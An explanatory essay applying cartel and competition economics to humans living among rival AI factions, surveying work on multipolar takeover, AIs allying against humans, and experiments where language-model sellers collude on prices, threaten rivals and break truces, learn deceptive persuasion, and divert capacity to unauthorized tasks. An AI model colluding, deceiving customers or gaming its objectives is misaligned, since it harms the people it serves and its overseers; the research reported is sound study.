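# Cartel and competition analogies for humans caught between rival AI systems

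## What the market analogy claims about humans and rival AI systems

The market analogy compares humans living among several powerful AI systems to buyers in a market with several sellers. Buyers usually pay less when sellers compete than when they agree on prices, and many countries have antitrust laws that forbid such agreements. Some writers on AI safety hope for similar protection if no AI system dominates, because competing systems would each have a reason to offer people better treatment than their rivals do. Other writers expect the systems to make agreements with each other that leave humans worse off. Whether humans would do better under rivalry or agreement depends largely on their role in the market, and some may have no role in it.

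### The scenario

An AI faction is one or more AI systems acting for a common goal, alongside or against other such groups. Suppose that several factions of similar strength exist, that none of them values humans for their own sake, and that humans are weaker than any one of them. The factions need not be hostile, but their goals take resources, and humans hold some of them.

Writers on the subject call a world with one dominant AI system unipolar and a world with several multipolar. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a 2023 draft, gave the name "polarity problem" to the question of how likely the unipolar outcome is, once at least one power-seeking AI with general abilities exists. In their simplest model the first such system attacks every potential rival as soon as it can, and the second prepares a defense as soon as it can. A single system wins whenever

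attack time < lag time + defense time,

where the lag is the leader's head start. The time a system needs to become capable of attacking at all drops out, because both need it. If the head start runs to months and an attack takes days, even a very quick defense comes too late, and the authors' sample probabilities for a world of that kind put the chance of a single winner at 92% or more. Several factions survive only where attacks are slow compared with the head start and the defense together. The model also assumes that AI systems cannot avoid conflict by bargaining, so it has nothing to offer on what happens when they agree.

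Other work makes several factions seem more likely. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) dispute the view of economists and antitrust scholars who expect the industry to shrink toward one firm. Those scholars reason that training is expensive while each further answer is cheap, and that more users bring more data and so better models. Several firms would not guarantee several factions, since systems from different firms could share a goal. In a January 2026 essay, Beren Millidge draws an analogy to multiplayer strategy games, in which a player who pulls ahead could beat any single opponent but faces a coalition. He thinks the likely result is an "AI-oligopoly", a small number of AIs in a more or less stable balance, unless one system improves itself extremely fast.

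### Sellers who compete and sellers who agree

Suppose two factions sell humans a service. Suppose also that demand, the relation between the price P and the quantity Q that humans buy, is P = 100 − Q. The most eager buyer would pay almost 100 for a unit, the next buyer slightly less, and at a price of 60 buyers take 40 units in total. Each unit costs the seller 20 to provide.

Consumer surplus is the most buyers would have paid minus what they paid. The textbook chapter *Demand, Supply, and Efficiency* draws it as the roughly triangular area between the demand curve and the price. Here it equals half the quantity sold times the gap between 100 and the price.

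Macmillan's *The Meaning of Oligopoly* defines a cartel as an agreement among producers to restrict output so as to raise their joint profits. Two factions in a cartel earn a joint profit of (P − 20) × Q, or (80 − Q) × Q, which is greatest when Q is 40. The price is then 60, the profit 1,600, and consumer surplus ½ × 40 × 40 = 800. The cartel leaves another 40 units unproduced, although each is worth more to some buyer than the 20 it would cost to produce.

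In *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* (1838), the mathematician Augustin Cournot worked out what happens without the agreement, using two owners of identical springs who each choose how much water to sell while taking the other's amount as given. In the present example, a faction whose rival sells q₂ does best by selling (80 − q₂)/2, and the same rule applies to the rival. Both factions satisfy the rule only when each sells 26.7 units. The total is then 53.3, the price falls to 46.7, and consumer surplus rises to 1,422.

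The cartel price earns both sellers more than competition does, but each can earn still more by selling beyond its share. Under an equal split, each sells 20 units and earns 800. If one raises its sales to 30, the price drops to 50, and the cheat earns 900 while its partner earns 600. The partner then has reason to respond, and Cournot showed that each further response moves them further from the monopoly result. He concluded that only a formal engagement could keep them at that result. OpenStax's *Collusion or Competition?*, another textbook chapter, describes the same incentive to cheat and adds that a handful of firms may compete so fiercely that their economic profits fall to zero.

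In 1883 Joseph Bertrand objected that sellers choose prices. If one faction charges 46.7 and the other 46, every buyer goes to the cheaper one. The other faction then undercuts that price, and the two keep undercutting each other until the price falls to cost, which is 20. Buyers then get 80 units at that price, the sellers make no profit, and consumer surplus is 3,200.

| How the two factions behave | Units sold | Price | Consumer surplus | Joint profit |
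|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cartel | 40 | 60 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Competition in quantities | 53.3 | 46.7 | 1,422 | 1,422 |
| Competition in prices | 80 | 20 | 3,200 | 0 |

Competition can therefore affect the buyer in quite different ways. Bertrand's result requires identical products, buyers who look only at price, and sellers who can each serve the whole market. AI factions might meet none of these conditions. In Cournot's model, adding rivals lowers the price, but slowly. The price in this example is 20 + 80/(n + 1) for n sellers, so it takes nine sellers to bring it down to 28.

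### Customer, supplier or bystander

All these figures are about buyers. To find out whether they apply to a given group of humans, one can ask whether the group has something the factions want, whether it can refuse to hand it over, and whether it can deal with another faction instead.

A customer can answer yes to all three. It pays a faction by choice, can keep its money, and can switch. A supplier also holds something the factions want, such as labor, land or permission, and sells it to them. Here the gain from rivalry runs through higher offers instead of lower prices, and it shrinks if the factions bid as one. Economists call a market with a single buyer, or with buyers who act as one, a monopsony. A supplier in a monopsony can still refuse to sell but has nobody else to sell to. (If humans pay for AI services in labor or land, they are customers and suppliers in the same deal.)

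The factions can harm or help a bystander that does not trade with them and may own nothing they want. Economists call such an effect an externality, a harm or benefit to someone outside the transaction that causes it. For example, people who live near a power plant cannot avoid its smoke by declining to buy its electricity.

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson models humans who have something valuable but cannot refuse to give it up. They produce zinc, and a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, can take it at will within its own area. The humans cannot punish the theft, but they can move part of their production into a rival's area. If the local AI cares enough about future income, it takes only some of the zinc so that they stay. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". The humans are neither customers nor suppliers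 in the ordinary sense, because nobody pays them and they lose zinc in every period, though less than they would if they could not move. The model assumes that some rival would take less, for example because it has little use for zinc or is more benevolent. If every rival took everything, moving would gain the humans nothing. Thompson notes that they would also lose the option of escaping to a rival if the AIs colluded.

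The same person can hold several roles. Imagine a farmer who buys crop forecasts from one faction, leases a field to another for a data center, and drinks from a well that both are draining. A price war makes the forecasts cheaper, and a bidding war for sites raises the rent the farmer collects. Both may also lead to more data centers, which would leave less water in the well. A pact between the factions to build fewer data centers would save the well but cost the farmer money.

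Suppose that, in the example above, each unit sold does 30 worth of damage to neighbors who buy nothing. The total damage is 1,200 under the cartel and 2,400 under price competition, because competing sellers sell twice as many units. Moving from the cartel to competition also raises buyers' surplus by 2,400, so humans as a whole still gain, but the neighbors lose. If the damage exceeds 60 a unit, humans as a whole do better under the cartel.

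### Two ways of reading the analogy

Writers on AI who prefer several systems to one differ on how having several would help. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein begin with a thought experiment in which each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If a single AI wins out, humanity has a 10% chance of safety, while in a large population about a tenth of the AIs would be advocates for humanity. With twenty AIs whose values were independent, the chance of at least one advocate would be 88%.

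The independence matters because developers who train their systems in the same way may fail in the same way. A bigger problem here is that the scenario sets the share of such advocates at zero, so the thought experiment does not apply. The paper also suggests that weak humans could have influence as members of a coalition, as small states do in international politics, and that suggestion still applies. Humans would then be suppliers of support, which would have to be worth something to much stronger factions. The paper also warns that humanity could end up a "civilian casualty" of long wars between AIs, which is the bystander's position. Its preference for several AIs is tentative and weakens as lasting conflict becomes more likely.

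The novelist David Brin (2023), in *can dumb apes plan for future ai*, comes closer to the antitrust idea. Competition under rules has worked, imperfectly, in markets, democracy, science, courts and sports, and he wants to extend it to AI. The leading systems would have to be separate enough to be rivals, and would earn rewards, perhaps memory and processor space, for exposing each other's faults. In *contemplating artificial intelligence* (2026), he describes the aim as a range of AI types wide enough to keep any monolith from forming. Brin's plan needs somebody to control the rewards and enforce the rules. As long as humans do, they have something the AIs want, but it is hard to see how they would keep it once every AI faction is stronger than they are.

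*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) describes ways humans might survive with little need to trade. An AI might stop a rival from exterminating humans because it thinks the rival would gain more from their extinction than it would itself, or it might be too busy with its rivals to attack humans. This is a fairly weak reason to expect survival, because it lasts only while the AIs' calculations favor sparing humans. In the paper's worst case, humans serve AIs as slaves, are later ignored, and are eliminated if they get in the way.

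Thane Ruthenis, in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (2023), expects rival AI systems to ally against humans rather than protect them. He imagines a tribe whose land two colonizing nations have reached. The nations hate each other far more than they dislike the tribe, and the tribe offers to help one against the other. But the nations meet much more often with each other than with the tribe, and they understand each other better. The enemy nation learns of the offer and makes a better one, and the two nations reach a settlement that harms the tribe. They can do this without loyalty to each other because they communicate faster and more fully with each other than either does with the tribe. Ruthenis supports the point with this story and a few brief comparisons, such as oligarchs who fear one another and still exploit the same population. These show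 how an agreement could come about, but not how often it would.

Millidge reaches a similar conclusion from the stalemate between coalitions. He thinks the obvious way out is for the AIs to share the universe in proportion to their power, which would leave humans little because they have little power. Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), treats the number of AIs as less important than whether humans keep any power, since many systems of comparable ability could disempower humanity while both competing and coordinating among themselves.

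Agreement among AIs need not be bad for people, though. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, considers superintelligent systems that each serve particular humans, and supposes that they might cooperate because a contest between them could go very badly for some of those humans. He calls the choice between one system and many "a real dilemma", since nobody can confidently predict how several would interact. Unlike his systems, the factions in the present scenario do not care about the humans involved, but they could still make peace for their own reasons and spare the people living between them.

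Much of this literature compares one AI with many. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, for instance, compares the danger of a single point of failure under one system with the constant risk of attempted takeovers among several. The cartel question is narrower. It asks whether humans should want several AI factions to compete or to agree. Cournot's buyers fare the same under an agreement among sellers as under a monopoly. Outside the market, the two can differ because factions that have made a pact can still fight each other.

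### The hopeful argument in steps

The case for welcoming rivalry needs at least these premises:

1. Several AI factions of similar strength exist, and none can eliminate or absorb the others.
2. Humans hold something that the factions want.
3. A faction that wants it has to buy it, because taking it would cost more or because something prevents the taking.
4. Humans can turn to another faction when one offers bad terms, at a cost smaller than the improvement.
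5. The factions compete for what humans offer and do not fix the terms among themselves.
6. The rivalry does less harm to humans as bystanders than it does them good as customers and suppliers.

If all six hold, humans do better under rivalry than under agreement.

The harm depends on which premise fails. If the factions agree on prices, buyers' surplus in the worked example falls from as much as 3,200 to 800. That is a heavy loss, but buyers still gain from trading, because anyone who would lose by it can decline. Buyers who cannot switch are in much the same position, since each faces a monopolist. Harm to bystanders is a separate problem because it can outweigh the gains from trade even when competition works perfectly.

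The analogy depends more on the premise that factions must buy what they want from humans rather than take it. Cournot's and Bertrand's models both assume that buyers' money is safe until they choose to spend it, so consumer surplus never falls below zero in either model. A faction that can take the money need not supply anything in return, and humans could end up with less than they had before the factions arrived. Whether AI systems would respect human property is disputed, and neither model can help settle the question.

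## Humans as customers whom rival AI systems compete to win

AI factions have a reason to compete for customers only if customers have something the factions can use. People exchange money for services, but also data about themselves, attention, votes, and legal consent, such as a signature that lets a company build on their land or act in their name. Some of these would lose much of their value if AI systems did most of the work that people do now.

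### What customers could still offer

People get spending money from wages and from assets such as land, shares and savings, and automation would affect the two differently. Suppose the residents of a town spend 100 a month, of which 80 comes from wages and 20 from rents and dividends. If AI systems take over three quarters of the paid work and wages fall in proportion, wage spending drops to 20. Rents and dividends might rise, because the factions want land and because the companies that residents own earn more. The town could even spend more than before, but the increase would all go to owners, and only as long as nobody took their assets. A resident with no job and no assets would no longer be a customer, but government payments could keep such people in the market as long as the government could still tax the factions or the owners.

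People's data and attention get much of their value from the money and votes those people have. A faction may want people's writing as training material, but it needs less of it once its systems learn mostly from their own work. A person's attention and information about what they want would stay useful, mainly to someone trying to sell to them or win their vote. Votes and legal consent would keep their value better, since an unemployed person's vote counts as much as anyone's. Factions would want both for as long as elections and courts settled matters important to the factions, such as who may build a power plant. In a heavily automated economy, what humans could offer would depend more on whether institutions still enforced their claims than on how useful they were.

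### Competition between AIs with different biases

Standard models of competition assume that a seller wants the buyer's money. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) instead studies AIs that try to influence what the user does. In its example, a doctor consults AIs about treatment. Each AI favors better treatments but also favors the drugs of the company that built or sponsors it. No single AI shares the doctor's goals, but each drug has only one manufacturer, so the biases cancel out on average if every company has an AI in the market.

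The general condition compares utility functions, which assign a number to how good each outcome is for someone. Let u(a, y) be the user's utility when she takes action a and the true state of the world is y, and let U₁ to Uₖ be the utilities of the k AIs. The condition is that for every action and every state

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε,

where the weights w are not negative and add up to 1, c is a constant, and ε is the error. In words, some weighted average of the AIs' utilities has to track the user's utility to within ε, apart from a constant. Geometrically, her utility function has to lie close to the convex hull of theirs, which is the set of all their weighted averages.

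A version of the doctor's case with invented numbers has two drugs and two types of patient. Each AI adds 0.3 whenever the doctor prescribes its company's drug.

| Patient | Drug | Doctor | Company A's AI | Company B's AI | Average of the AIs |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Type 1 | A | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| Type 1 | B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Type 2 | A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Type 2 | B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.85 |

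Each AI's utility is highest when every patient gets its own company's drug. But the average of the AIs' utilities exceeds the doctor's utility by exactly 0.15 in every row, so the condition holds with no error.

Suppose that half the patients are of each type, that only the AIs can tell the types apart, and that the doctor will hire one AI after trying both. If she hires company A's AI and it always recommends drug A, she averages 0.6. Company B's AI can win her over by offering to recommend whichever drug is better, which would give her 0.7. Its own average would then rise from 0.6 to 0.85, while company A's AI would lose only 0.05. In general, whenever the user does worse than she would with honest advice, switching to honest advice raises the AIs' weighted average utility by as much as it raises hers, so at least one AI gains by offering it.

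Collina and colleagues prove versions of this for three kinds of user. Each version concerns Nash equilibria, in which no AI could gain by changing only its own behavior, and compares the user's result with what she would get from a single AI that had exactly her goals.

A user who hires the best AI after an evaluation period, as the doctor did, does at most 2ε worse than she would with the ideal AI. A user who talks to all the AIs gets the same guarantee if the ideal AI could teach her the best action, for instance by sharing all its information.

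The remaining result covers a user who does not act strategically. In each round of conversation, she honestly reports what she expects from each action. At the end, she is more likely to pick actions that look better but does not always pick the best, a pattern economists call quantal response. She still comes close to the best possible outcome, provided that her own knowledge adds less once she also has the AIs' knowledge. The conversation may have to be extremely long. For a choice between two actions, the formula requires about 600 trillion rounds to reduce the estimation error to 0.1 with a 1% chance of failure. Real conversations might need far fewer rounds, but the theorem does not show that they would.

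For competition to help the human, the AIs must respond to each other as well as have different biases. Collina and colleagues show this with a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defense attorney. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and the judge gets a utility of 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The two advocates' utilities add up to the judge's. But if each advocate ignores the other and picks the messages that would work best on a judge who heard nobody else, the judge averages 5/3 instead of the possible 2, which is no better than if she convicted everyone.

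### Tests of the condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted average of AIs can match a human better than any single AI does. They had GPT-4.1-mini score 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset as an ordinary person would, and treated those scores as the human's. A hundred reworded versions of the prompt served as the imperfectly aligned AIs. The best weighted combination had about 52% less squared error than the best single AI. On MovieLens, where the target was the average rating that real people gave each film, the reduction was about 75%. The weights matter, because a simple average did poorly and on MovieLens was worse than the best single AI.

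The third test compared nine language models with human respondents in OpinionQA, a collection of American survey answers. The best combination again beat the best single model, and the error generally fell as the researchers added models. This is better evidence than the ETHICS result, in which one AI model stood in for both sides. But all three tests measured average error, while the formula limits the largest error over every action and state, so a combination that fits well on average can still be far off in the rare case that matters most.

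The researchers also computed equilibria of the hiring game for sets of up to five or six AIs. The user never did worse than the theory's lower limit, though in some cases she only matched it. In most cases, adding a second AI already helped her a good deal.

These results concern one user, or many with identical goals. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to users who want different things. A similar guarantee holds for all of them if each AI can treat each user separately. But competition can fail completely if each AI must behave the same way toward everyone, as a model that anyone can download does. In the paper's example, each of two AIs slightly prefers to inform one user but strongly prefers to keep the other uninformed. Because each AI must tell both users the same thing, both AIs reveal nothing.

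### When the assumptions fail

The condition is harder to meet than the doctor's example suggests. Each AI in that example cares somewhat about good treatment, whereas the factions in this scenario do not value humans for their own sake. If each AI cared only about selling its company's drug, the average of their utilities would be the same for every prescription, so it would not reflect patients' needs. Competition might still help the doctor, but the theorem would give her no useful guarantee. The factions would need a self-interested reason to want her to choose well, such as liability when a drug harms a patient.

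In the model, the human also takes the final action. The AIs supply information and care about what she does with it. An AI that can order the drug itself has no need to persuade her. Customers may also hand over the work voluntarily, and *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) examines what restrains an AI after that. In that paper's model, firm owners give an AI computing capacity but cannot enforce how it is used. The AI values both the firm's profit and a score from some unauthorized task, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. When AIs divert capacity to such tasks, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Useful work then becomes more profitable at the margin, which gives the AIs a reason to divert less.

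This restraint works only on an AI that cares about profit, and only through lower human wages. It weakens if diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits every firm, because such a loss cuts profits but doesn't change the AI's score. Pinter finds that the economy may then settle at either low or high diversion. As a rough check, Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible values, and their central estimates implied fairly low diversion.

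The AIs must also commit to their conduct in advance. Collina and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that a company trains a model at great expense and then deploys it with fixed weights, so users can learn how it behaves before relying on it. They add that the assumption fits less well as AI agents come to remember and adapt. An AI that behaves well while a customer evaluates it and differently afterward can win her without giving her what she chose it for.

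The proofs also don't cover AIs that collude, since a Nash equilibrium only rules out an AI gaining by changing its strategy alone. This is less of a problem within the model, because if the condition holds exactly, any agreement that left every AI that counts in the average better off than honest advice would have to leave the user better off too. But the model leaves out price. A high fee would benefit all the AIs at the user's expense, and they could agree to charge one.

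A bias that all the AIs share does the same damage without any agreement between them. Suppose that some patients would recover best with no drug, and that both AIs gain whenever the doctor prescribes something. Neither would gain from identifying those patients, and adding more AIs with the same bias would not help. But Collina and colleagues show that a large enough market will meet the condition if developers aim at the user's goals and their errors are random and independent. By their formula, with ten actions and ten states, about 415 AIs are enough for a 95% chance of keeping the error within 0.1. That is far more than a handful of factions, whose developers' mistakes also may not be independent.

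### Competing for an audience

The user in these proofs knows how each AI behaves and draws the right conclusions from what it tells her. Experiments with less careful audiences have had worse results. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences with sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. The model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the one they preferred. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning version, and a second, text feedback, also taught it to predict what the audience thought of both versions.

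Training raised the models' win rates against their untrained versions by 0.1 to 7.5 percentage points. El and Zou then had GPT-4o flag harmful content. The table gives the percentage of messages it flagged before training and after training with text feedback.

| Flagged content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
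| Populism in elections | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Encouraging harmful behavior on social media | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. For example, one sales pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

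Some of these changes are very small. The 40% increase in Qwen's misrepresentation amounts to about four more pitches in a thousand, and its sales barely improved. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the figures come from different training methods. The method with the 6.3-point gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members described by traits such as age and income instead of by biographies. Misrepresentation and populism again rose, by 18% and 19% on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behavior fell slightly.

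It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from rivalry. The models learned from what the audience liked, and a monopolist that trained its model this way might get similar results. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with one persuader and no competitor. Its models played prosecutors in historical London trials and earned a reward for raising a simulated juror's belief in the defendant's guilt. When the juror started out skeptical, fabricated claims per trial rose from about one to more than six. Some fabrications were probably not deliberate, since the models often failed to recognize them as false when asked. Competition may make companies more eager to train for persuasion, but the harm seems to come from rewarding persuasion when the audience cannot check the facts.

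Wei and colleagues could reduce the problem by penalizing bad tactics, instructing the models in honest ones, and training them on a few honest examples. But a faction indifferent to humans would do this only if customers noticed the difference.

### Switching costs and hidden quality

Customers who notice bad service may still stay because leaving takes money, time and trouble, which economists call switching costs. For an AI service, these might include moving years of records, teaching a new system one's preferences, and connecting it to bank accounts and work software. Suppose a rival offers a year of service for 20 and moving to it costs the customer 15. Her current supplier can then charge up to 35 before she gains by leaving that year. It can also let quality slip by a similar amount.

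Sellers know in advance that they can overcharge customers who are locked in, so they may compete hard for new ones, for example by offering the first year for 5. A customer who then pays 35 for the second year has paid 40 in all, the same as two years at 20. Competition can therefore compensate her in advance for the later overcharge. This depends on several AI factions competing for her when she signs, and on her future business being worth the discount. Someone about to lose their income would get no such offer, and people who are already locked in can no longer bargain.

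Other customers could leave easily but see no reason to, because they cannot tell that the service is bad. A patient may not know even after recovering whether the treatment was necessary. Economists call such services credence goods. Suppose careful advice costs 20 to produce and careless advice costs 10, and buyers cannot tell them apart. Competition pushes the price toward 10, and the careful seller has to cut corners or leave the market. The price war that was best for buyers of identical products leaves these buyers without the careful advice they wanted. The problem would grow as AIs became more capable than their customers, because customers could check less of the AIs' work.

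There are early signs of both shoddy work and deception among AI sellers. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), AI agents under one set of conditions drifted toward using less text and giving less accurate answers, although nobody had told them how payment worked. *Evolving Deception* (2026) had AI agents bid for work and found deception rates above 0.84 without any encouragement to deceive. When agents were explicitly permitted to deceive, they put more deception into their bids, but the simulated buyers did not choose them more often.

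### Rival AIs as inspectors

Customers who cannot judge an AI's work might get another AI to judge it, which is part of the appeal of Brin's plan to reward AIs for exposing each other's faults. He complains that most people in the field picture AI as a corporation's slave, a blob that spreads everywhere, or a single all-powerful system, all of which he thinks lead to disaster. He would instead give each powerful AI its own identity, so that others can hold it responsible for what it does. Reason's *Artificial Intelligence* presents the same plan in terms of customers choosing whom to hire. People could demand ID from AIs that want their business, then set the AIs against each other as they already do with lawyers.

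Brin also hopes that AIs would choose to maintain such a system, because open competition has found more errors and created more wealth than hierarchies have. He admits that AIs might struggle to stay separate enough to compete sincerely. His human examples also involve people of roughly similar abilities. A lawyer may be cleverer than the client, but the judge and the opposing lawyer can usually follow the argument.

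The most serious objection is that humans would have to tell true accusations from false ones. A rival can gain customers by inventing a fault as well as by exposing a real one. The plan should work best where an accusation is easier to check than the work it concerns. An AI that finds a security flaw in a rival's software can prove it by breaking in while the customer watches. An AI that warns that a rival's treatment plan will shorten patients' lives in twenty years cannot give a similar demonstration, so the customer must still decide which AI to believe.

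## Whether rival AI systems would collude instead of compete

An AI hired to inspect another AI's work is of no use to customers if the two have agreed to praise each other, just as a second seller is of little use to buyers if it has agreed to match the first one's price. Cartel members have a reason to cheat, but some cartels last for years. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites a long-running cartel of truck manufacturers, whom the European Commission fined 2.93 billion euros in 2016. It also lists what helps a cartel survive: a small number of members who deal with each other repeatedly, a way to detect cheating, a credible punishment for it, large gains from agreeing, and obstacles that keep newcomers out. A handful of AI factions could meet most of these conditions.

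### Why some cartels last

In the earlier example, each of two factions earns 800 a period in the cartel, and either could earn 900 by cheating. If they meet every period, the cheated partner can retaliate, most simply by never cooperating again. Both then sell the competitive quantity and earn 711 each. The threat is believable because, once each expects the other to sell that quantity, neither can earn more by selling a different amount.

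Whether the threat works depends on patience. Let δ be the value today of 1 unit of profit next period, so that a faction with a δ of 0.9 treats 100 next period as worth 90 now. Keeping the agreement is worth 800 + 800δ + 800δ² and so on, which adds up to 800/(1 − δ). Cheating brings 900 now and 711 in every later period. The faction therefore keeps the agreement if

800/(1 − δ) ≥ 900 + 711δ/(1 − δ).

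Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives the general condition:

δ ≥ (deviation profit − cartel profit)/(deviation profit − competitive profit).

Here that is (900 − 800)/(900 − 711), or about 0.53. The risk that the relationship will end also lowers δ. A perfectly patient faction that sees a 50% chance each period of its rival disappearing has a δ of 0.5, which is below 0.53, so it cheats. If both factions know which period is the last, both will cheat in it because no punishment can follow. Since they will cheat in the last period anyway, they have no reason to cooperate in the one before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so the agreement fails from the start.

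Fiercer competition doesn't always make a cartel harder to sustain. Suppose the factions set prices instead of quantities. A cheat who charges slightly under 60 wins every buyer and earns almost 1,600, but the price war that follows leaves both with no profit. The cartel then holds if δ is at least (1,600 − 800)/1,600, or 0.5, because the harsher punishment makes up for the greater temptation. Adding members does make a cartel harder to sustain. With five factions, each earns only 320 from the cartel, while a cheat can still take almost 1,600, so δ has to be at least 0.8, rising to 0.9 with ten factions.

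All this assumes that the partner notices the cheating at once. George Stigler's *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) treats detection as the central problem for a cartel, since members can give secret discounts. A seller that cannot see its rivals' prices has to infer cheating from lost customers, but it may have lost them by chance. Stigler pointed out that governments help cartels when they open sealed bids in public, because every member then learns what the others bid. In the example, if cheating goes unnoticed for four periods, δ⁴ has to reach 0.53, so δ must be about 0.85.

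AI factions might notice cheating and respond within seconds, which would make it much less attractive. A faction that values next year's profit only half as much as this year's still values tomorrow's at 99.8% of today's. If its rival can retaliate by tomorrow, even a faction this impatient has little to gain from cheating for a day.

Patience makes collusion possible but does not guarantee it. When δ is high enough, the factions can sustain many different prices between 20 and 60, and competing in every period remains an equilibrium too. They still have to settle on one price, which is harder if they can't meet to discuss it. This difficulty is why many economists thought tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement, was rare among people.

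### Experiments with AI sellers

Calvano and colleagues showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that fairly simple programs can learn tacit collusion. Their sellers used Q-learning, a method that finds out by trial and error which action pays best in each situation. The programs set prices for competing products, saw the resulting prices and profits, and could not communicate. The researchers measured the outcome by the profit gain,

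(actual profit − competitive profit)/(monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under competition and 1 under a perfect cartel. With two sellers it was usually between 0.7 and 0.9, and it fell to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own price in response, and both then gradually returned to the high price. So the programs had learned to punish cheating. They started from random prices, though, and needed hundreds of thousands of rounds, which few businesses would put up with.

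In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. Each agent had instructions to maximize long-run profit and could write notes to itself about its plans. The instructions didn't mention collusion, but prices still settled above the competitive level. Small changes in wording affected prices, which were lower but still above competitive when the instructions reminded the agents that undercutting a rival usually sells more.

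Smaller models can now do something similar. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes pairs of sellers run by a seven-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Each unit cost $1, and the sellers began within five cents of the competitive price. The table gives averages over 300 periods and 20 repetitions.

| Instructions to both sellers | Average price | Profit gain |
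|---|---:|---:|
| Benchmark: competition | $1.47 | 0.00 |
| Benchmark: perfect cartel | $1.93 | 1.00 |
| Maximize profit | $1.67 | 0.44 |
| Maximize profit, with a notice that behavior is monitored | $1.62 | 0.28 |
| Maximize profit and avoid collusion | $1.90 | 0.19 |
| The same, with a definition of a cartel | $2.07 | 0.01 |

Incompetence explains the last two rows better than defiance does. The sellers charged $2.07, more than a monopolist would, and earned about what they would have earned by competing. Customers were still worse off. Similar instructions worked better on GPT-5.4. A high price is therefore weak evidence of collusion unless the sellers also profit from it.

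*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) better answers the charge of incompetence. Its language models chose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering their costs, without knowing the formula that linked output to price. The models chose well and prices stayed competitive when their rivals were programs that always played either the competitive quantity or the best response to recent results. When the models played each other, they held back production, and the price sometimes reached twice the competitive level. (The abstract says "200% above", which would mean three times.) Their investment decisions stayed close to the best available, so they apparently could optimize. In markets with firms of different sizes, the large and medium firms held back, while small ones often produced at least as much as they would under competition.

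### Vending machines run by language models

The sellers in those experiments could not talk to each other. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, lets its agents send emails. In its Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location for a simulated year, each trying to make as much money as it can. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got all three of its competitors, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, to agree on prices. According to the website Claude World, they agreed to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Futurism reported that when the price of water rose to $3, Opus 4.6 congratulated itself on its "pricing coordination".

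Later models also policed their agreements. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 joined an agreement and raised its prices for the main drinks by about 34%. It frequently threatened rivals with a price war if they undercut the agreed price, and told one rival that its reserves were the smallest and it would run out of money first. This matches the punishment strategy from the theory, except that the model announced it in an email.

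Some models seem to collude more often than others. In the arena runs for Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), only Claude Fable 5 proposed price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. In separate simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, two equally collusive models would differ by this much about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, and a larger share of its emails concerned coordination.

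The cartels were no more stable than theory predicts. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol and its rivals all bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, waited for the others to agree, and then charged $2.14. This reduced its margin from 65 cents to 64 but could win it nearly every customer, because customers in the arena almost always choose the cheapest option. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all its runs, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

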